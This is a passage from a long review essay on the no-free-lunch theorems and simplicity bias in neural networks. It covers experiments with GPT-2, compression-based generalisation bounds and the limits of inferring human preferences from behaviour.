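This clear pattern has two other possible explanations. First, GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of text, in which constant sequences, even numbers and squares are common, so it could have learned which sequences people write down without having a general preference for short programs. Second, the more complex sequences tend to have larger numbers. Thirty digits hold 30 terms of the sequence 2, 2, 2, … but only ten complete terms of *i*⁴, so the model has fewer terms to infer the rule from.

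### Untrained GPT-2

Untrained networks avoid the first problem. Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-2, a smaller model from 2019, random parameters and had it generate a string of ten symbols using only two tokens, the units of text that such models read and write. They did this a million times, with new parameters each time. They measured a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so a string of ten zeros has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Simple strings are rare by this measure. Only 10 of the 1,024 possible strings have a complexity of 3 or less, while 918 have a complexity of 7 or more.

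The untrained networks produced low-complexity strings exponentially more often than high-complexity ones. They also predicted the next symbol of simple strings better than chance. By Wolpert's theorem, their accuracy must average 1/2 over all 1,024 strings, so they did worse than chance on some of the others.

For strings of 100 symbols, the researchers compared the average complexity of 100,000 samples from each source.

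| Source of the strings | Base | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untrained | 98.00 | 97.99 | 98.00 |
| GPT-2, trained | 60.81 | 48.41 | 46.34 |

Fair coin tosses averaged 98.36. With so many samples, the difference between coin tosses and untrained networks is far too large to be due to chance, but it is only 0.4% of the average. Training lowered the average by another 37 to 52 points. On this test, nearly all of GPT-2's preference for repetition came from its training data rather than its architecture.

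Even the small initial preference may be narrower than a preference for simplicity. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained transformers random sequences of 1,024 tokens and recorded which token they ranked first as the continuation. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and no preference among them, each would come first about 0.002% of the time. In a small GPT-2 model, a single token came first 5.20% of the time with one set of random parameters, and a different token 6.75% with another. In a model of the same size built like Meta's LLaMA-2, the figure was 0.07%.

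Li and colleagues traced the effect to the activation function, which treats positive and negative totals differently and so pushes the network's internal representations of all inputs in a common direction. The attention mechanism, which averages over earlier tokens, adds to this push. Such a bias would make some simple strings common even without a general preference for simplicity. Suppose each untrained network writes one of the two symbols 60% of the time, independently at each step, and the favoured symbol varies from network to network. Constant strings of length ten then turn up about three times as often as under coin tosses, but alternating strings slightly less often. The large gap between the two architectures also means results for GPT-2 need not hold for later models.

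### Choosing among 100 million models

People often take the no-free-lunch theorems to mean that an expert has to inspect each problem and pick a suitable learner. Goldblum and colleagues reply that a program could make the choice by testing every candidate on held-out data. Suppose it tests 100 million models on the same 20,000 examples and keeps the one with the lowest error. With equal weights and a 1% chance of failure, the finite-class bound gives a margin of

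√((ln 10⁸ + ln 100) / (2 × 20,000)) = √(23.03 / 40,000) = 0.024.

The chosen model's true error is therefore at most 2.4 percentage points above its error on the held-out examples. The published figure is 3.4 points because the calculation omits the 2 under the square root. That limit is still correct, but looser than the one the formula gives.

The number of candidates matters little because it affects the margin only through its logarithm. Squaring it, to 10¹⁶, raises the margin only to 3.2 points. Goldblum and colleagues think this explains a 2019 finding by Recht and colleagues. After years in which researchers had compared models on the same test photographs, the best image classifiers kept almost the same ranking on newly collected ones.

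They go further and suggest choosing among all models that a short program can express, since 280 characters of code are enough for a good vision model. They expect tens of thousands of examples to suffice. At seven bits per character, 280 characters make 1,960 bits, which gives a margin of 18 points with 20,000 examples and 8 points with 100,000. These margins are better than no guarantee, but they are too wide to separate good models from mediocre ones.

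This calculation does not depend on the data being simple. The margin would be the same if all 100 million candidates preferred complicated functions. If the labels were coin tosses, the procedure would correctly show that the best candidate was about as good as guessing. The result is another version of the guarantee for cross-validation. It counters the claim that selection must be done by hand, but it does not explain why any candidate is good.

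Goldblum and colleagues also tried to remove the choice by building one learner that suits both small and large training sets. They fitted polynomials with a penalty that grew with the square of each term's degree, so that the learner used high powers only when the data required them. On three target curves, it did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial on small training sets and a high-degree one on large training sets. However, they used a penalty ten times weaker for the most complicated curve than for the other two, so they still did some of the tuning by hand.

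In a second test, they combined GoogLeNet, a fairly small convolutional network, with a larger transformer, either ViT or Swin. They trained the two networks separately, mixed their outputs, and penalised the weight on the transformer so that the mixture would rely on GoogLeNet where GoogLeNet fitted the data well. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
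|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin | 74.7% | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| GoogLeNet + ViT | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |
| GoogLeNet + Swin | 93.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |

The mixtures nearly matched the better of their two parts, except that GoogLeNet with ViT fell three points short on CIFAR-100. But all three datasets consist of photographs, and the mixtures worked because one part already suited each dataset. The single networks' results show how much a specialised bias helps when data are limited. On CIFAR-100, the convolutional network beat the more general ViT by 27 points.

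### Why data might be simple

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) look to physics to explain why real data might be simple. There are 2^(2^*n*) yes-or-no functions of *n* yes-or-no inputs, so a typical one takes 2^*n* bits to describe, which for *n* above 260 is more than the number of atoms in the universe. Yet networks with a few million parameters classify photographs with a million pixels. The functions people care about must therefore be a tiny, unusual minority.

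Lin and colleagues consider the probability of an observation given its cause, such as the probability of an image given that it shows a cat. Physicists call the negative logarithm of this probability the Hamiltonian, and in physics it tends to be a polynomial of degree 2 to 4. Physical influences are also local, meaning things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and the same laws hold at every place and time.

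Each of these properties removes parameters. Suppose a microphone records the air pressure at 1,000 moments. A general polynomial of degree 2 in these measurements has about 500,000 coefficients. If only neighbouring moments interact, a few thousand are left. If the rule is also the same at every moment, only three or four are left.

Networks can compute such polynomials cheaply. For any smooth activation function σ that curves at zero, the sum

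σ(*u* + *v*) + σ(−*u* − *v*) − σ(*u* − *v*) − σ(*v* − *u*)

is nearly proportional to the product *uv* when *u* and *v* are small. Four hidden units can therefore multiply two numbers as accurately as one likes, and a network for a polynomial needs only slightly more than four units per multiplication.

Depth helps because the processes that produce data often work in stages. To make a picture of a cat, one might pick the animal's colour and posture, project its shape onto a plane, and add a background. Each stage is easy to specify, even though the resulting distribution over images is very complicated. A deep network can undo the stages one by one, while a shallow network may need many more units to do everything at once. Lin and colleagues proved that multiplying *n* numbers in a single hidden layer takes at least 2^*n* units. For 20 numbers that is more than a million, whereas a deep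 network that multiplies them in pairs needs about 80.

The argument is plausible for images and sound, but Lin and colleagues note that a simple physical process can produce data with no simple description if some of the variables go unrecorded, or if the instruments record complicated functions of them. For drawings, text and music, they say only that they expect these to resemble the natural data that inspired them. They examine what networks can represent and what resources this takes, but not how networks learn. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) takes up this omission and argues that the interesting question is how networks find the functions that work.

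Simple laws do not guarantee learnable data either. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that Kolmogorov complexity does not account for how long a program takes to run or how hard it is to find. A cryptographic generator can turn a secret 128-bit key into a billion bits of output. The output has low complexity because a short program and the key reproduce it, but if such generators are as secure as cryptographers believe, no practical learner can predict the next bit better than chance. So even if data and networks are both simple in Kolmogorov's sense, the data must also have patterns that a learner can find with limited computation. The label compressions meet this stricter requirement because trained networks produced them.

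### Wilson's case for a soft preference

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote the 2024 position paper, generalised its practical advice in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He argues that learners should rely on preference biases, which he calls "soft", and have as few restriction biases as possible.

Wilson again uses a polynomial as his running example. The learner minimises its error on the data plus a penalty of γʲ × *w*² for each term, where *w* is the coefficient of *x*ʲ and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 4 on *x*² and 1,024 on *x*¹⁰. The learner returns a straight line when the points lie on one, but a polynomial of degree 150 can still pass through every point when the data are pure noise. In Wilson's experiments on three problems, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised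 polynomial of degree 15 at every size of training set.

The example is meant to make Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels less mysterious. Wilson argues that the weighted finite-class bound, extended to infinitely many functions, could always have explained the result. To compute the bound, one trains a network, measures its training error, compresses its file, and enters the file size. Fitting random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly requires a file of about 166,000 bits, which makes the margin exceed 100 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. Much smaller files suffice for the true labels. Using a refined version of this method, Lotfi and colleagues proved in 2022 that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence.

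This improves on bounds that treat all functions in a class alike. The calculation shows that a compressible network with a low training error will generalise, but it doesn't explain why training produces a compressible network. Wilson thinks compressible functions occupy most of the parameter space that fits the data, and cites the guess-and-check experiments. Proofs about matrix factorisation later in 2025 showed that this is not true of every architecture.

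He also reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do, and calls the reason an open question. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives theoretical support for a related claim, that a language model's complexity per training example falls as its size and training data grow in the best proportion. The effect was not very pronounced in the paper's compression experiments.

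Wilson sees further support in the history of the field. Researchers moved from hand-made features to separate networks for images, text and tables, and then to transformers for everything, although the no-free-lunch theorems seemed to imply that each kind of problem needs a different learner. A language model trained to complete text can forecast time series about as well as models built for the purpose. He also mentions a finding that transformers trained on images can treat shifted copies of an image more consistently than convolutional networks, which have this consistency built in. A soft preference and enough data can evidently replace a hard restriction, though the poor results of ViT on CIFAR-100 suggest that this can require a lot of data.

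### Tests on later models

Several later studies examine which kind of simplicity networks prefer and where that preference comes from. *ALTA* (2024) compares two programs that a transformer could use to solve the same task, one with 7 rules and the other with 31. The trained transformers behaved more like the 31-rule program, which needs fewer layers to run, so the number of rules was not a good predictor of their preference.

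*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) examines transformers that infer a rule from examples in their input, without changing their parameters. A transformer trained on both simple and complex tasks preferred the simpler rule when a simple and a complex rule both fitted the examples, but one trained only on the complex task did not. The preference in this kind of learning therefore came from the mix of training tasks.

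The closest support for the general claim comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They assume that a network picks the rule *p* with the lowest total of

*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*),

where *L* is the cost of describing the rule in bits, *N* is the number of examples, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's mistakes cost. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits and loses 0.3 bits per example, while a better one takes 1,000 bits and loses 0.1. The crude rule wins up to 4,500 examples and the better one after that.

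They tested this by training networks to sort handwritten digits into small and large. The digit's shape determined the label, but its colour was an easier and less reliable clue. A watermark at the edge of the image was more informative, but a network could use it only by memorising many arbitrary patterns. As the training set grew, the networks switched between clues in the order the formula predicts.

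The same preference can do harm. A network that classifies by colour fails when the colours change, just as a classifier of water birds and land birds fails if it relies on water in the background. More data fixes this, but with still more data the network may start relying on the watermark, which is equally useless on images from a new source. Marty and colleagues conclude that simplicity helps with new conditions only within a certain range of data sizes. The value of *L* also depends on the learner, since it is lower for a rule when the network already has the right building blocks. The result therefore supports a preference for what is simple for that network, which may not be simple for another.

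Two studies from 2026 compare newer language models with an explicit prior over short programs, a comparison the GPT-3 experiment made only loosely. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) tested 26 models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on sequences of digits from 177,591 short programs. By the bound for mixtures, a predictor that gives a simple counting rule a weight of 10% can fall at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind that rule. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Part of this loss reflects uncertainty about what kind of text the models were reading, because they also gave some probability to continuations that no program in the class produces.

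Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a tiny computer with five kinds of instruction. They used the results to calculate the exact prediction of a prior that favours short programs. They tested 105 configurations of language models, the largest open one with 675 billion parameters, along with leading commercial systems. Of the 46 whose probabilities they could examine, 45 were further from the exact prediction than a rule that gives 0, 1 and "end" equal probability at every step.

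The models may still have a preference for simplicity, favouring programs that are short in some other language. Thirteen instructions of five kinds amount to about 30 bits, and a change of programming language can easily alter complexities by more than that. Nobody had told the models which computer was in use, so Ozelim and Zenil say that a gap between the models and the short-program prior is no sign of irrationality. But the models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, and larger models did better without coming any closer to that prior.

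## Whether shared simplicity answers the theorems (2018 to 2026)

If real data and neural networks share a bias toward simple functions, the no-free-lunch theorems are still true but matter little in practice, as Goldblum and colleagues concluded. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, dated August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this bias explains why a network picks one function from the many that fit its training data, but not why that function should be right about new cases.

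### Simple classes and simple functions

Classical learning theory links simplicity to generalisation by a theorem, but "simple" there describes a whole class of functions, one that can fit few labellings. A class of individually simple functions is usually small, because there are few short descriptions. But a small class can also consist entirely of complicated functions, and the same guarantee applies to it, as it did to the cubics in the modulo-19 problem. The computer scientist Judea Pearl observed in 1978 that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental" to such arguments.

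This theorem can't explain the success of large networks, because training can make them fit even random labels. Noise makes the problem worse. If 10% of all labels are wrong at random, even the best possible function disagrees with 10% of new labels, while a network that fits its training set perfectly has zero training error. The gap between the network's training error and its error on new labels is therefore at least 10 percentage points however many examples there are, so no theorem can show that it shrinks to zero.

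The newer explanations therefore concern single functions. Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, proposes that a learner should choose the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly, and calls this a very pure form of Occam's razor. His proposal would explain double descent, in which test error falls as a class of functions grows, rises until the class is just large enough to fit every training example, and then often falls again. Once a class can fit every example, a larger class that contains it has a smoothest fitting function that is at least as smooth.

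All this helps only if smoother functions predict better. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of a single function to generalisation, like the classical theorem for classes of functions, though they do not claim to have checked every result. They suspect that people overlook this gap because the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar rule of good method.

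The assumption also includes a choice of units. Suppose a learner predicts a bowl's rating as *a* times the honey plus *b* times the nuts. It has seen one bowl, with a spoonful of each and a rating of 1. Among the pairs that fit, it picks the one with the smallest *a*² + *b*², as gradient descent does in linear models when it starts from zero. Then *a* and *b* are both 1/2, and the predicted rating for a spoonful of honey alone is 0.5. If the learner measures nuts in grams, at ten grams to the spoonful, the same rule gives *a* = 1/101 and *b* = 10/101, and the prediction for honey alone drops to about 0.01. Each answer is the "simplest" in its own units, so a defender of the assumption has to explain why small coefficients in the chosen units should lead to good predictions.

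### Three ways to fill the gap

The most direct answer to the theorems is that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a proposal by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, who takes it as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that nobody can ultimately justify this principle, but argues that we must adopt some principle like it to explain how induction works.

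Sterkenburg and colleagues think that "the world is simple" is too strong a claim about the whole of reality to explain much. They also think it gets the explanation backwards, because the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that success is what needed explaining. This second objection seems too quick, since scientists often infer a cause from its effect and then use the cause to explain the effect. The inference is weak only if nothing else supports the cause. Simple laws would not be enough to explain the success anyway, because they can produce data that no practical learner can predict.

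Another answer is that people make the data simple. Scientists decide what to record, standardise their measurements and sort the results into categories. This work may leave patterns that a machine can find, even if nobody put them there deliberately. An image classifier receives only the colour values of pixels and has to find the useful regularities itself.

This extends Webb's point from 1996 that people choose features they expect to be informative. It fits curated collections such as CIFAR-10 fairly well, but language models less well, because their developers collect almost any text on the internet. Sterkenburg and colleagues say this hardly counts as constructing data. But people wrote the text for other people to understand, which may matter more than how developers collected it.

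A more modest answer is that the assumption holds only in certain fields. Batterman and Woodward argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that photographs have specific statistical properties, including correlations among many pixels and patterns that recur regularly at different scales. In their view, deep networks succeed on photographs because they are good at finding this structure.

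This is probably the most promising of the three answers, since anyone can measure such properties. It is also close to what Wolpert asked for, a statement of how the real distribution differs from the uniform one. But Sterkenburg and colleagues call it a retreat. It replaces one principle for all of learning with a separate investigation of each field, and the structure it finds may not be a kind of simplicity.

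### What compression and past success can show

Defenders can reply that the weighted finite-class bound is already a theorem about single functions. Lotfi and colleagues refined this bound to guarantee a compressed network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the bound is useful only when the functions that fit the data happen to have large weights. Lotfi and colleagues expected them to, because real datasets have a "tremendous amount of structure", which is the assumption in dispute.

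Once a network has fitted 50,000 photographs and been compressed to a small file, the guarantee depends on the file's measured size rather than on a belief that the world is simple. The only other requirements are that new photographs come from the same source and that nobody chose the file format to suit the labels. It is not yet known why training found such a network, or whether it will find one for the next dataset.

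Defenders of shared simplicity can cite past successes as evidence about the next dataset. They can point out that similar networks have worked on photographs, speech, text, airline delays and clicks on advertisements, which would be a remarkable coincidence if these subjects had nothing in common. Critics can reply that inferring the next case from past ones is itself induction. Ebtekar and colleagues, who are sympathetic to a revised form of simplicity, write that past experience cannot be the "root justification" of an inductive bias, because the theorems apply to a series of problems as well as to a series of inputs.

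That rejoinder refutes any claim to have escaped Hume's problem of induction, but it gives engineers no more reason to stop using neural networks than Hume gave people to stop relying on experience. A narrower but more worrying problem is that some of the evidence is nearly circular. Goldblum and colleagues' networks could compress labels only to the extent that they predicted them well, so this compression does little to explain why networks predict well. The bzip2 test did not use a neural network, but it measured patterns in the inputs, which can be highly regular even when the labels are random.

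### Tasks that need abrupt functions

A better test is to weaken a network's preference for simplicity and see where that helps. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this by changing the shape of the activation function. Earlier work had traced much of the preference to the ReLU, the usual activation function.

They let a program design the curve for each dataset. It described the curve by its height at about 50 points and joined these with straight lines, so the curve could be smooth, jagged or periodic. The program trained a network with the current curve, adjusted the curve to improve the network's performance on held-out data, then repeated both steps. Each round began with new random weights and a new split of the data, so that the curve would not suit only one network. The researchers measured complexity by how much a trained network's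 output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

They tried more than 20 datasets, and the results depended on the kind of task.

| Task | Effect of the learned curves |
|---|---|
| Classifying images | Little or no gain over ReLU |
| Predicting the class number of the same images | Clear gain, with more complex functions |
| 16 tables of real data | Closed the gap to decision trees |
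| Images with an easy and a hard clue | Could shift the network towards either clue |
| Arithmetic such as addition modulo 27 | About ten times faster learning on modular addition |

On the image classification tasks, a curve that started as a ReLU became very similar to the GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. Teney and colleagues conclude that researchers had found a nearly optimal design for photographs by trial and error, largely because they tested their designs on photographs.

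The second row is the cleanest comparison, because only the form of the answer changed. The network had to output the digit as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. If a smudged digit is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, a classifier can split its probability between the two, but a network trained to minimize squared error will output 5.5, which is far from both. Getting such cases right requires an output that jumps sharply between similar images. The more complex networks were more accurate on these tasks, whereas accuracy and complexity were unrelated on classification.

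Tables often contain similar jumps. A shop's sales may change abruptly between Saturday and Sunday, although the day number changes by only one. Plain ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide the data with sharp cuts. The learned curves removed this disadvantage, and separate curves for each input column sometimes beat the trees. But the best level of complexity varied between tables, and a simple function worked best for some.

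In the two-clue test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and during training either half was enough to determine the label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit. When the digit was random and only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. With one learned curve, the network relied more on the photographs, but after enough training it still relied mainly on the digits.

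These results are evidence against the idea that the usual preference for simplicity suits every problem. They are less clearly evidence against Kolmogorov complexity, because Teney and colleagues did not measure it. Addition modulo 27 takes one short line of code, yet its answer changes whenever either number changes. A learner that favoured short programs should learn it easily, but ReLU networks learn it with difficulty, which suggests that their preference is closer to smoothness than to short programs. Data and networks may therefore be "simple" in different senses.

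The experiments used small, plain networks, and the program tuned each curve to a particular dataset, so the results do not show that large models have the same weakness. However, a single curve learned from 22 arithmetic tasks together raised average accuracy on them from 19.9% to 61.5%, so the improvement was not limited to one task. Teney and colleagues accept that the usual preference is very effective on average. This is compatible with the theorems, which only rule out a preference that is best everywhere.

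Mingard and colleagues defend the built-in preference for simplicity, but also describe it as one of many biases that networks probably have. They warn that too strong a preference would make complex functions hard to find.

The other biases matter most on small datasets such as CIFAR-100, where a convolutional network easily beat a more general transformer. If building the right structure into a network saves it from learning 100,000 bits of description, the saving with 50,000 training images is 2 bits per image, which is large compared with the 3.3 bits in a label with ten equally likely classes. With a billion images, the saving is only 0.0001 bits per image. A general preference for simplicity may be enough when data are plentiful, but a learner with few examples still needs someone to choose a suitable design.

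### Inferring what someone wants

In all these tasks, someone can eventually check the answer. Relying on simplicity is harder when nobody can. Armstrong and Mindermann studied one such case, working out what people want from what they do, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2018.

Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and they usually assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes. For example, a student who wants to meet a deadline may expect a paper to take two weeks, start a month early and still finish late.

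Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The person's policy, π, specifies what they do in every situation, and a pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if *p*(*R*) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy.

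Suppose a person chooses between hot and cold oatmeal and likes one of them better. There are four possible planners.

| Planner | Choice if the person likes hot | Choice if the person likes cold |
|---|---|---|
| picks what the person likes | hot | cold |
| picks what the person dislikes | cold | hot |
| always picks hot | hot | hot |
| always picks cold | cold | cold |

If the person always takes the hot bowl, four of the eight pairs fit. The person likes hot oatmeal in two of them and cold oatmeal in the other two. The same tie occurs with any finite set of reward functions. A planner can respond to each reward function in any way, so every reward function has the same number of planners that produce the observed policy. This is the counting argument of the original theorems, with reward functions in place of labels. More observation cannot help, because the observer already knows the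 whole policy.

Someone who wants to help this person therefore can't tell whether bringing hot oatmeal is the best choice or the worst. Tossing a coin to decide halves the greatest possible loss, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this limit from a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues.

### The simplest explanations of behaviour

A preference for simplicity normally breaks such ties. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that here it does not, because some absurd explanations are very simple. They describe three that fit any policy π:

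- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof that the three absurd pairs are simple starts from any pair that fits the person. Running that pair produces π, and a short piece of code can then turn π into any of the three. If the shortest pair that fits takes a million bits and the extra code takes at most 200, each absurd pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits, so it is among the simplest explanations. The argument assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short.

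A separate result shows that a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour has an opposite that fits equally well. Let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative. Then −*p* applied to −*R* produces the same behaviour as *p* applied to *R*. A person who seeks what they like behaves exactly like one who hates those same things and seeks them anyway. The two descriptions are about equally long, since "pick the highest" is no shorter than "pick the lowest". An assistant that settled on the second description would work against everything the person wanted.

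The first result supports the conclusion only if the sensible pair is much longer than the shortest one, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but did not prove. Under the universal prior, each extra bit halves a program's probability. If the sensible pair were the shortest and the absurd ones took 200 bits more, the prior would favour the sensible pair over each of them by a factor of 2²⁰⁰.

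Their main argument for it is that a sensible pair must contain a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A sensible pair must specify how strong this effect is in each case and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs don't need this detail, because they treat every action as perfect or every action as equally bad.

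But the detail also affects behaviour, so any program that produces the behaviour must account for it too. Armstrong and Mindermann think a sensible pair still adds a lot, because people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions. If behaviour alone determined what is preference and what is error, we would expect more agreement. This makes the conjecture plausible, but the shortest program for a person's behaviour might still contain something like goals and a way of pursuing them.

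One can also object that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and some of these pairs are also absurd, such as an empty beginning and a law that lists everything that ever happens. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. However, a physicist who only wants to predict events can use any pair that gives the right ones. Someone who wants to help a person has to know which part of that person's behaviour was a mistake, and two pairs with identical predictions can give opposite answers. The result therefore shows that some questions remain open even after a learner can predict everything, not that simplicity fails at prediction.

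Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann considered measures that also count running time, but the planner that ignores the reward takes about as long to run as computing the behaviour directly. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because each absurd planner-reward pair has one trivial part.

Looking inside the person might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident manner that he has the stronger hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but a program for the first Alice would examine the cards, while a program for the second would examine Bob. We can use this difference only if we know which of her internal states stand for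 the cards and which for Bob's behaviour, and that is difficult to work out for a human brain.

### Replies that add assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions that no observation of behaviour can supply. These normative assumptions, as they call them, are about what people want or what counts as a mistake. In most later work, researchers accept this conclusion and ask how few such assumptions are enough. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the problem in terms of information. A planner and a reward function together contain more information than the policy they produce. In the oatmeal table, picking one of the eight pairs takes 3 bits, but observing the choice of bowl supplies only 1.

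Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This alone is not enough, because someone who always does the opposite of what they want is also consistent. So they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

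They tested both versions on simulated people with known biases, who moved around a grid collecting rewards. Learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But this gain was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network to imitate planning instead of an exact planner that was slightly wrong about the person. At least with the methods of 2019, making a rough assumption about human bias worked better than leaving the planner free to learn any bias.

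More recently, in *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that it could infer rewards from behaviour without an explicit planner. They proved that with enough data no method can do better, however irrational the behaviour, and the method worked well on simulated robot tasks.

This turns the problem back into ordinary supervised learning, so new behaviour must come from the same source as the training examples, and someone must supply the correct rewards for those examples. The programmer of a simulated robot knows its rewards, but for people somebody has to decide what they really wanted, which could not be worked out from behaviour alone.

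Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hong and colleagues that in some settings an arbitrarily small error in the planner, the model of how a person behaves, can lead to an almost arbitrarily large error about what that person wants.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that some biases make a person's reward easier to infer when the observer knows the bias, so irrationality itself is not the obstacle. In one example, a rational person walks past a small reward to reach a larger one, whatever the small one is worth. A short-sighted person stops for the small reward if it is worth anything, which shows the observer that it has value.

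Knowledge about the particular person can also help. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Ben, who picks up a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can. If we already know that he hates anchovies, the second explanation is more likely. People usually reason about each other this way, but if we learned Ben's tastes by watching what he ate before, we had to assume then that he knew what he was eating.

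Armstrong (2020) returned to the theorem in *Learning human preferences* because he thought readers were taking it either as irrelevant or as proof that nobody can know what anyone wants. In the optimistic case he describes, a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", would teach a program roughly what a preference is, and it could then learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. Without those examples, the program might treat the texts merely as behaviour to predict, and not as evidence about what people want.

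In Armstrong's pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. He thinks anchoring is formally very close to a matter of taste, and that biases differ so much from one another that they may not form a natural category. A program would then classify the labelled examples correctly but misclassify the others. Greater intelligence would not help, just as it would not help an image classifier whose training labels left the categories unclear. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Where the two differ, at least one must reflect a bias, though someone still has to judge which.

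Researchers now face the same problem with AI systems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can objectively measure whether a system has goals. Tests of behaviour depend on prior assumptions about what goals and agents are, and tests of internal states depend on what those states mean, as in the case of Alice. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is less pessimistic, and tries to judge an agent's actions against what the agent believes about its surroundings. But it warns that agents built on language models are unlikely to fit the usual assumptions that behaviour is optimal or differs from the optimum only by random noise.

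## Whether the bias can itself be learned (2005 to 2026)

A learner might get its bias from earlier data if the current data cannot supply it. An engineer who has solved hundreds of problems knows which learners tend to work, and a program could gain the same kind of experience. In meta-learning, a program treats each past problem as one training example and learns how to approach the next problem.

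### Earlier problems as examples

Giraud-Carrier and Provost argued in 2005 that the no-free-lunch theorems do not rule out learning the bias. Someone who picks a learner by hand must already know, at least roughly, which problems will come up. Meta-learning only requires assuming that some kinds of problem are more common than others, because the program can discover from past problems which kinds are common.

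The argument works if future problems come from the same source as past ones. Suppose someone tests 100 learners on 1,000 past problems, drawn independently from one source, and keeps the one with the lowest average error. The finite-class bound applies with problems in place of examples. With 95% confidence, the chosen learner's average error on new problems from that source is at most 6.2 percentage points above its average on the old ones.

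Liu and Guyon (2021), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, asked when a program that knows the source perfectly can use this knowledge to recommend better algorithms. It cannot always do so, because if the source were uniform over all target functions, every learner would perform equally well on average and the program would have no reason to recommend one over another.

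The assumption that the source of problems stays the same is Hume's Uniformity Principle applied to learning problems. Wolpert considers running several algorithms on real problems, recording the results, and training a model on those results to predict which algorithm will do best next time. That model is also a learner, so the theorems apply to it too.

### The theorem for a series of problems

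Ebtekar and colleagues prove this even for a learner that sees the whole target function after each problem. There are *N* problems, each with a target function that assigns one of *k* labels to each of *n* inputs. After *m* problems, *k*^((*N*−*m*)*n*) sequences of target functions agree with everything the learner has seen. Each of the *k*^*n* possible functions comes next in exactly *k*^((*N*−*m*−1)*n*) of these sequences.

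The proof reduces this to the ordinary theorem by numbering every possible target function. A series of problems is then itself a function, whose input is a position in the series and whose label is the number of the target there. This larger function has *N* inputs, and the learner has seen the labels of *m* of them. By the usual count, every label is equally common at an input the learner has not seen.

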